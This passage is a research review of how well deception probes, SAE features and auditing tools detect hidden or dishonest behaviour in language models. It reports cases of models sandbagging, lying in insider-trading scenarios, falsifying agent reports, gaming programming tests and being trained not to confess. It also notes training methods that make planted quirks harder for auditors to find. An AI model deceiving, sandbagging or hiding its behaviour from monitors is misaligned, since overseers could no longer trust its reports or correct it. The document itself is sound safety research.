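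Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's design with two Qwen2.5 models and found that these probes withstood quantisation and fine-tuning better than standard ones. They used the same prompts as Duan's refusal monitor, the least fragile of the four, so the harder test on privacy has yet to be done. The method can also fail when models differ more. Their probe to predict whether a maths solution would be correct had an AUC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, whereas a probe trained directly on that model reached almost 0.79.

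### Deciding when to recheck

Duan recommends rechecking monitors after every change that trains the weights, however small, and making quick spot checks after quantisation. To help developers with many monitors decide where to start, Duan trained a predictor that uses only information available before the recheck, such as the layer, the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. When it ranked cells from a family of updates left out of its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a left-out model, the advantage almost disappeared (0.67 compared with 0.64). Each check takes only about 300 labelled prompts, so a developer with a few monitors can recheck them all.

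Measuring how far the activations have moved is a poor substitute. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters during LoRA fine-tuning, using seven directions fixed before training for traits such as honesty and harmlessness. Two fine-tuned Llama models moved almost equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Harmless training data could also cause large movements.

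The frozen directions were still useful once Nghiem and colleagues had calibrated them. For each model, they fitted a regression to predict the measured rate of misaligned answers from movements along all seven directions. On new fine-tuning datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. They warn that a different model or training method may require a new calibration. Their task was also easier than a monitor's in one respect, because they averaged activations over 115 prompts and didn't have to classify each one.

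### Sparse autoencoders on fine-tuned models

Training a set of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to reuse existing ones when a model changes. The most common change is fine-tuning a base model into a chat model. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced a chat model's middle-layer activations with reconstructions from an SAE trained on its base model. The Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat models predicted text almost as well with these reconstructions as with those from an SAE trained on their own activations.

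Reusing the SAEs didn't work in Gemma v1 2B, where chat training had changed the weights unusually much. In all three models, the reused SAEs also failed on the less than 1% of activations that had extreme lengths, mostly at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. These failures were severe enough that the researchers excluded those activations from their main comparison. Training the Mistral SAE on 5 million more tokens solved this problem, far fewer than the 800 million used to train one from scratch.

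Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the features of this retrained SAE were still interpretable. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured changes in the activations and SAE features of Gemma 3 1B after fine-tuning it separately on four tasks. The average cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning never fell below 0.96. The average similarity between the SAE's feature activities on the same text fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer after training on logical inference, but was still 0.874 in an early layer after the same training.

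The contrast is smaller than it seems, because a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. A rotation of that size moves an activation by 28% of its length and is nearly half the average angle that David and colleagues found between different prompts in a Llama model. An SAE also exaggerates some changes because it sets a feature to zero whenever its input falls below a threshold, so a tiny change can switch off a weak feature. Chopra found that the list of active features changes considerably, but a feature's label can still be accurate even if the feature fires in different places.

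Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, looked for individual features that survived fine-tuning. They trained a much smaller, one-layer model on English and Python, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories. Only 959 features, about 6% of the original dictionary, had a match in either copy with a correlation above 0.8. A feature for assigning variables survived, but the best match for a Python error-handling feature had a correlation of only 0.41.

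The 6% probably exaggerates the loss. Horn and Elliott trained a new SAE for each model, and SAEs can learn different features from identical data if their random starting points differ. Some features that disappeared from the dictionary may therefore still be in the model.

### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the base and chat models at once. Each feature has one activity level for a given text but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero length, researchers call the feature "chat-only" and may conclude that fine-tuning created it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the standard training method makes many features look chat-only when they are not.

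The fault lies in the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. For feature $j$ with activity $f_j$, the penalty is proportional to

$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

where the two $d_j$ are its directions. Suppose that a concept needs a direction of length 1 in the chat model and only 0.15 in the base model, that its activity is 1, and that the penalty has a weight of 0.4. A base direction of length $x$ then costs

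$$(0.15 - x)^2 + 0.4x$$

which is lowest at $x = 0$. The same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 0.8. The crosscoder labels the concept chat-only although the base model has it too, more weakly.

The penalty also does not discourage duplicate features. A single shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $f_j(1+1)$. A chat-only feature and a separate base-only feature for the same concept have a combined penalty of $f_j(1+0) + f_j(0+1)$, which is the same amount. A researcher could then report that fine-tuning had removed one concept and added another when nothing had changed.

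To detect these mistakes, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature could help reconstruct the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the standard crosscoder failed their test for being specific to the chat model. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features directly instead of penalising length, so a duplicate feature takes up a second place within the limit. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

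The researchers also checked whether the features affected behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the output came to the real chat model's. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the most chat-specific half did no better than the rest. The BatchTopK features included several for refusing different kinds of request and one for false statements by the user. Minder and colleagues caution that even a correct chat-only label doesn't prove that fine-tuning created a concept, since fine-tuning may have changed when an existing concept becomes active.

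### Circuits located before fine-tuning

Researchers sometimes look for the neurons behind a task and fine-tune only those, hoping to leave the rest of the model undisturbed. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, argue that this can mislead them when the task is new, because the model doesn't yet have a mechanism to find. The neurons that matter before training can differ drastically from those used for the task afterwards. They propose training briefly on 1% of the training data, then extrapolating to estimate which neurons will matter at the end.

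Circuits for abilities that a model already has may be more durable. Minder and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing circuits. In either case, a developer can rerun the faithfulness test on the updated model.

### Feature damage after quantisation

The probe results make quantisation look almost harmless, but Duan found more damage in SAE features. For *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Duan ran the same text through full-precision and quantised versions of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M and read both with the same SAE. A feature survived if its activity in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. Developers usually check a quantised model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, so Duan recorded that too. These are the results for Gemma:

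| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Features with correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved while almost a fifth of the features fell below the survival threshold. The improvement is probably measurement noise, since perplexity got worse at 8 bits, where rounding is finer. This result supports Duan's warning that a good perplexity score doesn't guarantee intact features. Most of the affected features at 6 and 7 bits became less precise but were not lost.

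Duan's two studies are compatible. A probe only has to keep two groups apart, and it adds up thousands of numbers, so many small rounding errors can cancel out. A single SAE feature is more vulnerable to rounding, especially if it is weak. At 6 bits, only 5% of the Gemma features with the lowest peak activity survived, compared with 92% of those with the highest. A developer can therefore use peak activity in the full-precision model to estimate which features are at risk.

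The two studies also rounded weights differently. The probe study included more careful 4-bit methods, while the feature study used only round-to-nearest, which visibly damaged the model at that precision. Developers mostly use 8-bit or 4-bit formats. Nearly all features survived at 8 bits, but Duan's experiments don't show how many would survive the better 4-bit methods.

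## Lie-detecting probes trained on instructed lies

A developer can recheck a harmful-prompt monitor after an update by reading the test prompts and deciding which ones are harmful. A monitor for deception by the model itself is harder to check, because whether a false answer is a lie depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by telling models to lie, so that they know which answers are meant to be dishonest. But developers worry about models that deceive without being told to, and they have few confirmed examples of this.

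### Building a probe from paired instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one. A researcher takes a simple factual statement, such as the size of a blue whale, and inserts it as the model's response. The model processes the statement once after each of two system prompts (the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation). One prompt reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". The researcher then trains a logistic regression to predict from the response's activations which prompt preceded it.

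The two responses are identical, so the probe can't rely on their wording. The researcher also leaves out the last five tokens, so that the statement breaks off before it becomes clearly true or false. The only difference left is the instruction's effect on the model's internal state. Natarajan and colleagues score a new response by averaging over its tokens, again leaving out the last five.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on much richer scenarios than these. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie. Another scenario tests for sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The probe's AUC was above 0.96 on such datasets, even though it was trained on one-sentence facts.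 However, it sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

The same method did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-9B. Its AUC averaged 0.689 over ten datasets and was 0.518 on sandbagging, barely better than chance. Gemma's smaller size may be part of the reason, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

### False statements, obeyed instructions and intent to mislead

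A false statement, an obeyed instruction to deceive and an attempt to mislead often occur together in test scenarios, but they can come apart:

| What the model does | Says something false | Follows an instruction to deceive | Tries to mislead someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names last year's champion because its training data are old | yes | no | no |
| Gives a wrong answer because the system prompt asks for one | yes | yes | unclear |
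| Leaves out a product's known fault so that a customer will buy it | no | no | yes |
| Gives wrong answers on a test so that its developer will release it | yes | no | yes |

The training pairs differ only in the instruction, but developers want to detect attempts to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to progress is the lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as attempts to mislead. Chughtai is also an author of the Apollo paper.

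They compare the problem to studying deception in animals. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be exploiting its owner's belief that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical would help to distinguish these explanations. A language model needs similar tests, in which researchers change the situation and check whether the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the other person.

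Existing test scenarios mostly lack this kind of evidence. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, casts the model as a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and steady voice, then assured him that all was well. Under MASK's rules, this reply is a lie, but Gemini seems to have been writing fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to fool anyone. The same objection applies to the insider-trading scenario because it also gives the model an elaborate role.

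In another test, a user said the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon and asked for a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. It may have been trying to refuse within the required format, or it may have tried to deceive the user and failed to hide it.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. A researcher might therefore be wrong to label the claim a lie just because Gemini gives its real name in other contexts.

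### Probes that detect the instruction

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) presents direct evidence that a probe can respond to the instruction instead of the lie. Kumar asked four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts, and trained probes on the models' answers. The probes' AUC was at least 0.998. But in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these failed lies almost exactly like the successful ones. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.998 for the failed lies and 1.000 for the successful ones.

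Kumar suggests that such a probe could still monitor intent, since it detects when a model is operating under deceptive instructions. An operator who can read the instructions would have limited use for it. The probe would be more useful if a model that decides to deceive on its own enters the same internal state, but an experiment in which every lie follows an instruction can't test that.

The probes were also sensitive to style. When Kumar asked the models to answer like a pirate, in slang or in six other styles, the average AUC on the largest model fell to 0.485. It was highest on the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.759. Kumar attributes the difference to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the surface cues that the probes had learned.

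Kumar then trained new probes on neutral answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The results for the largest model on those four unseen styles were:

| Layer | Training data | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Neutral answers | 0.485 |
| 34 | Neutral answers | 0.921 |
| 34 | Neutral answers and four other styles | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that narrow training data makes the probes fragile, and training on varied styles did help. But most of the recovery came with the move to a different layer, before any varied training. The layer may not explain all of the recovery, because the 4-billion-parameter model's score on neutral training also rose between the two experiments, from 0.778 to 0.916. The largest model's probes scored above 0.99 on neutral answers at both layers, so a developer who tested only on neutral answers would have had no reason to prefer layer 34.

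### Lies without an instruction

Two studies of Llama models tested whether probes trained on instructed lies can detect spontaneous ones, and got very different results. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, wrote scenarios that gave Llama-3.1-70B an incentive to deceive without instructing it to, and used another language model to label the answers. A probe trained on instructed lies had an AUC of 0.918 on the spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUC of 0.999 on instructed ones.

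Luikham also compared the directions that separate honest from deceptive answers in the two settings. Their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. The directions in the two settings therefore share a component but are far from identical.

This is the best evidence in favour of training on instructed lies, although 0.918 is probably optimistic. Luikham trained the probe at the last token of the prompt and applied it to the response, a combination chosen because it worked best on the spontaneous examples. A developer without such examples couldn't have chosen it on that basis. Training on instructed lies also transferred poorly when the probe was used to classify lies by type. It correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

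Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied using lie detectors to decide which answers human experts should check during a model's training. They trained probes on DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and deceptive answers to questions about sensitive information in the prompt. They measured how often the probes scored a deceptive answer higher than a truthful answer to the same question. In Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the probes nearly always did so for instructed lies, but performed at or near chance on spontaneous lies.

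Comparing answers to the same question is a stricter test, because a probe can't score higher just by detecting which scenarios tend to produce lies. But this difference in strictness probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Luikham found that a probe applied only to the end of the prompt had an AUC of 0.604 on spontaneous lies, so the scenario alone was a weak predictor of lying.

The labels may also help explain the probes' low scores on spontaneous lies. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' examples, a religious leader asks an AI that manages deliveries whether his community's donations are being shipped safely, and an audit has found that packages containing explosives got through. The answer labelled deceptive tells him about the explosives in almost the same words as the answer labelled truthful. The probe gave both a 9% probability of being a lie, which seems reasonable.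 If many of the spontaneous examples are like this, the probes did better than their scores suggest. The sample of spontaneous lies was also small.

The detectors raised many false alarms when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Qwen models, using data from MASK. When they set the probes to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat, the probes also flagged over 30% of that dataset's truthful answers. An operator would at least notice this problem, because many of the flagged answers would turn out to be true.

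### Different kinds of lie

A probe may also fail because lies differ from one another. Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, collects several kinds of lie that open models generated themselves. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested seven types of probe on four of these kinds of lie, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table compares a logistic regression trained on other lies with one trained on half of the dataset being tested, for the deeper of two layers.

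| What the model lies about | AUC, trained on other lies | AUC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUC of 0.13 means that the probe scored truthful answers as more deceptive than lies 87% of the time. The activations therefore contained useful information, but the probe's scores were reversed, and an operator would need labelled lies of that kind to discover this. At the default threshold, the probe detected almost none of these lies. More flexible probes did no better on average, and SAE features performed about as well as ordinary activations.

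The right-hand column gives an optimistic upper bound on probe performance. Those probes read the model's state after a follow-up question about whether it had just been deceptive. They were also trained and tested on the same dataset, so they could use the same shortcuts as the harmful-prompt probes. For instance, when a model denies knowing how to do something hazardous, a probe could score well by detecting a refusal.

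Natarajan and colleagues tested whether a better pair of instructions would produce a probe that works for every kind of lie. They wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, evasions and forgeries, along with control pairs and many rewordings of the basic honest-versus-dishonest contrast. They then trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and tokens. Instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the training facts 2.5%. The share for instructions was almost the same in a second model, Llama-3.3-70B. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they varied the instructions much more than the facts.

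Choosing better instructions improved a universal probe only slightly. The probe with the best average on separate validation examples raised the mean AUC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised it from the same baseline to 0.797.

A developer could not count on the larger gain, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on that dataset. With 16 candidates, some will do well by luck. To check for this, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes were partly real.

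The researchers also generated new examples of each type of deception, knowing in advance which probe matched each type. The matching probe beat the standard probe for 12 of the 16 types but was among the three best for only 8. Knowing what kind of lie to expect therefore helps, but it doesn't reliably identify the best probe.

Some of the improvement came from fewer errors on honest answers. The standard probe often flagged fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a model playing a Boeing spokesperson who truthfully answered an airline executive's question about whether the company had known of software faults in the 737 MAX. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies classified this answer correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

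They recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception matter most to them and consider combining several specialised probes. But false alarms add up when probes are combined, much as they did for the maximum-based probes for Gemini on long prompts. If 16 independent probes each flagged 1% of honest answers, about 15% of honest answers would trigger at least one of them. The real figure would be lower, because many of the probes give similar scores.

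### Choosing components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to make a single probe transfer better by restricting what it can use. They trained probes on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. First they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They kept the first 100 directions $u_i$ and built probes from a subset $S$ of them:

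$$s = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,(u_i \cdot h) + b$$

The weights $w_i$ always came from the role-play data. To see how well such a probe could do at best, Yoo and Skapars added one direction at a time, using labelled examples from the target dataset to pick the most helpful. They selected 8 to 15 directions on average. The resulting probes performed nearly as well as probes trained on the target data, and much better than probes trained in the ordinary way on the same role-play data. Keeping the directions that the ordinary role-play probe weighted most heavily gave no such improvement.

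A developer wouldn't have labels for the target data, so the researchers also tried a method that doesn't need them. For each direction, a language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described how they differed, and rated how well this difference would carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 directions that received the top score twice.

| Test | All activations | Directions chosen by description | Directions chosen with target labels |
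|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On insider trading, the descriptions raised the score from the ordinary probe's 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the best possible selection (0.929). On sandbagging, they closed 25% of the gap. A second insider-trading test left little room for improvement because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

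The insider-trading result is more encouraging than that of Kantamneni and colleagues, who recovered little of the lost accuracy when they used descriptions to remove spurious SAE features. But it is one success with one model and one training set, and the method helped least with sandbagging, which Kumar calls arguably the most safety-critical type of deception. The researchers also haven't tested whether the model uses the chosen directions when it deceives.

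### Validating a deception detector

An operator can guard against silent failure in a harmful-prompt monitor by regularly testing it on prompts known to be harmful. No comparable set of known deceptions exists for testing a deception monitor. Smith and colleagues consider several substitutes and find each useful but incomplete.

One alternative to training on instructed lies is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and the detector would miss cases where the model misleads someone by omission. Another is to use the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is clear. But every confirmed example then contains a written plan, so a probe could score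 well on these examples by detecting talk of deception and still miss a model that doesn't write its plan down. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to give a model a false belief or a habit of lying, but they must then check that the model holds the belief and isn't just repeating a trained response.

Smith and colleagues see some promise in agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. If an agent reports that it ran a test and the log shows that it didn't, the report is false, though it may be a mistake rather than a lie. *AgentDecept* (2026) evaluates probes in this kind of setting, including a probe for falsification that had an AUC of 0.979 on records of Gemini agents at work. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.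 Even the 2% rate would be a burden in long tasks, because a harmless task of 20 turns would have a $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$ chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent.

The researchers replayed the records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations instead of Gemini's. Such a probe can pick up signs of falsification in the text, but it has no access to any intention of Gemini's that is not expressed in the text, and detecting such intentions is the main reason to want a deception probe.

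Probes trained on simple instructed lies might still generalise to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't claim that the probes will fail, but they are concerned that nobody can currently test whether they will. Without evidence that a detector could be trusted, a developer would struggle to justify an expensive response to an alarm, such as pausing a model's deployment, even if the detector worked.

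## Auditing tools tested on planted and on natural behaviours

Researchers who lack confirmed examples of a hidden behaviour can create some. In an auditing game, they fine-tune a model to have a secret, such as loyalty to a particular country, and challenge an investigator to find it. They test a tool by comparing investigators' success with and without it. In a 2025 game organised by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so newer studies use language-model agents as investigators.

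Developers want to use these tools on real models, whose faults nobody planted. A good score on planted behaviours is useful to them only if natural behaviours leave similar signs in a model's activations.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Two recent tools produce ordinary sentences instead of scores or lists of features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations given to them as input. An investigator chooses a stretch of text and can ask, for example, what word the audited model is hiding. They concluded that their oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests.

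A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models. A verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards both for making

$$R(V(h)) \approx h$$

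Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers can't directly grade a text description of it. They grade how well the activation can be reconstructed from the text instead. An SAE has a similar objective, but its description is a list of features. In both cases, training rewards a description for containing enough information to rebuild the activation, with no separate reward for explaining why the model behaves as it does.

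### Why planted behaviours are easy to read

Fine-tuning on a single topic changes a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with that topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

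$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the passage, $j$ is the position of the token, and all activations come from the middle layer.

They then converted $\bar{\delta}_j$ into words with a method called Patchscope. Depending on the model and type of organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also used $\bar{\delta}_j$ as a steering vector. When they asked a steered model trained on false cake-baking advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a heading for a cake-baking method.

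An agent based on GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms when it saw these results and could send five prompts. Without the results, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with its value in the original model. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning documents worse, and two of them predicted ordinary text better. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat model left little or no readable trace.

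So a tool can do well in an auditing game by detecting a side effect of how researchers planted the behaviour. Adding one unrelated passage to the training data for every ten documents about the planted facts made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, and this may partly explain why the traces weakened.

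### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare models that show the behaviour equally often. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 61 small model organisms based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The planted quirks were harmless ones: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in conversations about the military.

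They planted each quirk in seven ways. Three methods fine-tuned a finished model, one on example conversations, one on documents describing the quirk, and one on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Three more did the same with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, integrated DPO, altered part of the data in OLMo's original preference training and repeated that stage, which is closer to how a real model might acquire a quirk by accident.

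The researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the models in each group showed the quirk about equally often. With a few exceptions, rates were within 6 percentage points of the integrated model's. The researchers then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The two lenses convert activations into likely next words.

Success still varied widely, and the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Repeating the cake experiment with the training data in a different order barely changed the results, so luck in training probably doesn't explain the variation. The source of the data also mattered. Submarine models trained on synthetic data were harder to interpret than those trained on data adapted from existing datasets, although both mentioned submarines equally often.

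The most consistent result was that integrated DPO made quirks hard to find with oracles and steering. Distillation was often at least as effective at hiding them. In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model that already has the quirk. The researchers trained 96 students, none of which shared its teacher's base model. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk.

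| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distilled, teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled, teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled, teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to interpret because their fine-tuning data has an unnatural style. A student model is not trained on that data and learns the quirk only from answers in the teacher's normal style.

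Mixing in unrelated data was not a reliable remedy here. Across eight comparisons with the oracle, it lowered success substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues didn't hold the strength of the behaviour constant, which may explain part of the disagreement but can't easily explain all of it, because in two of their three models the planted facts weakened much less than the traces did.

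These models have about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, and results may differ for larger models. But the tools had an advantage in the main results because they could compare each organism with the model it came from, and they generally did worse without that comparison. A developer auditing a new commercial model often has no earlier version known to be free of the fault.

### What makes a model organism realistic

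Two organisms can show a behaviour equally often without being equally good stand-ins for a real model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, describe two of the cake models that both showed the quirk 71% of the time, although one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself uselessly. They recommend also checking an organism's general knowledge, the quality of its conversation, and whether its reasoning and activations still resemble the original model's.

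By these measures, training had badly degraded some published model organisms. One set, trained to follow a secret rule when deciding whether to buy a car, scored 86% as high as the original model on conversation and 47% as high on the naturalness of its reasoning.

The evidence doesn't show that realistic organisms are always harder to audit, so researchers can't treat existing scores as upper limits. Among 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in Llama-3.1-8B in a medical setting. For a bias about patients' race, the Jacobian lens revealed more relevant words in models that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but for a bias about gender, it revealed fewer in models that had kept more conversational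 ability (−0.40).

A badly damaged model may be hard to interpret because its representations are disordered, while a well-preserved model may be hard to interpret because the training left few traces. Both effects could be present, but the evidence is correlational and can't show that they are.

Wang and colleagues advise researchers to use DPO, which did less damage than copying target answers, and then to move the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

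$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

For one organism with a bias about age, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the biased answers about as frequent as before and made the model more like the original. They advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason, because it made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, so researchers don't agree on how to build a realistic organism.

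### Evidence that investigators failed to use

In an audit, an investigator has to find relevant information, recognise it and follow it up. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 organisms based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appeared in four versions, which combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

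The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the organism and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They repeated each audit 16 times.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
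| Dictating the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model produce text outside its usual role, where it may reveal what it learned in training. None of them reads the model's activations. Without a helper model to write varied prompts, the same techniques gave no improvement over ordinary chat.

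Interpretability tools helped with the easiest targets. On models that had the behaviour planted with documents and the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The success of text completion also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. It worked best on models trained on documents, perhaps because such models continue a blank page with text like their training documents. No tool added more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

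Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool's output contains good evidence but the investigator does no better with the tool than without it. They found three causes.

- Investigators underuse tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.
- Unhelpful output distracts them. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted its effort on these. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the organism about a third as often as agents without them.
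- They don't turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One organism cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

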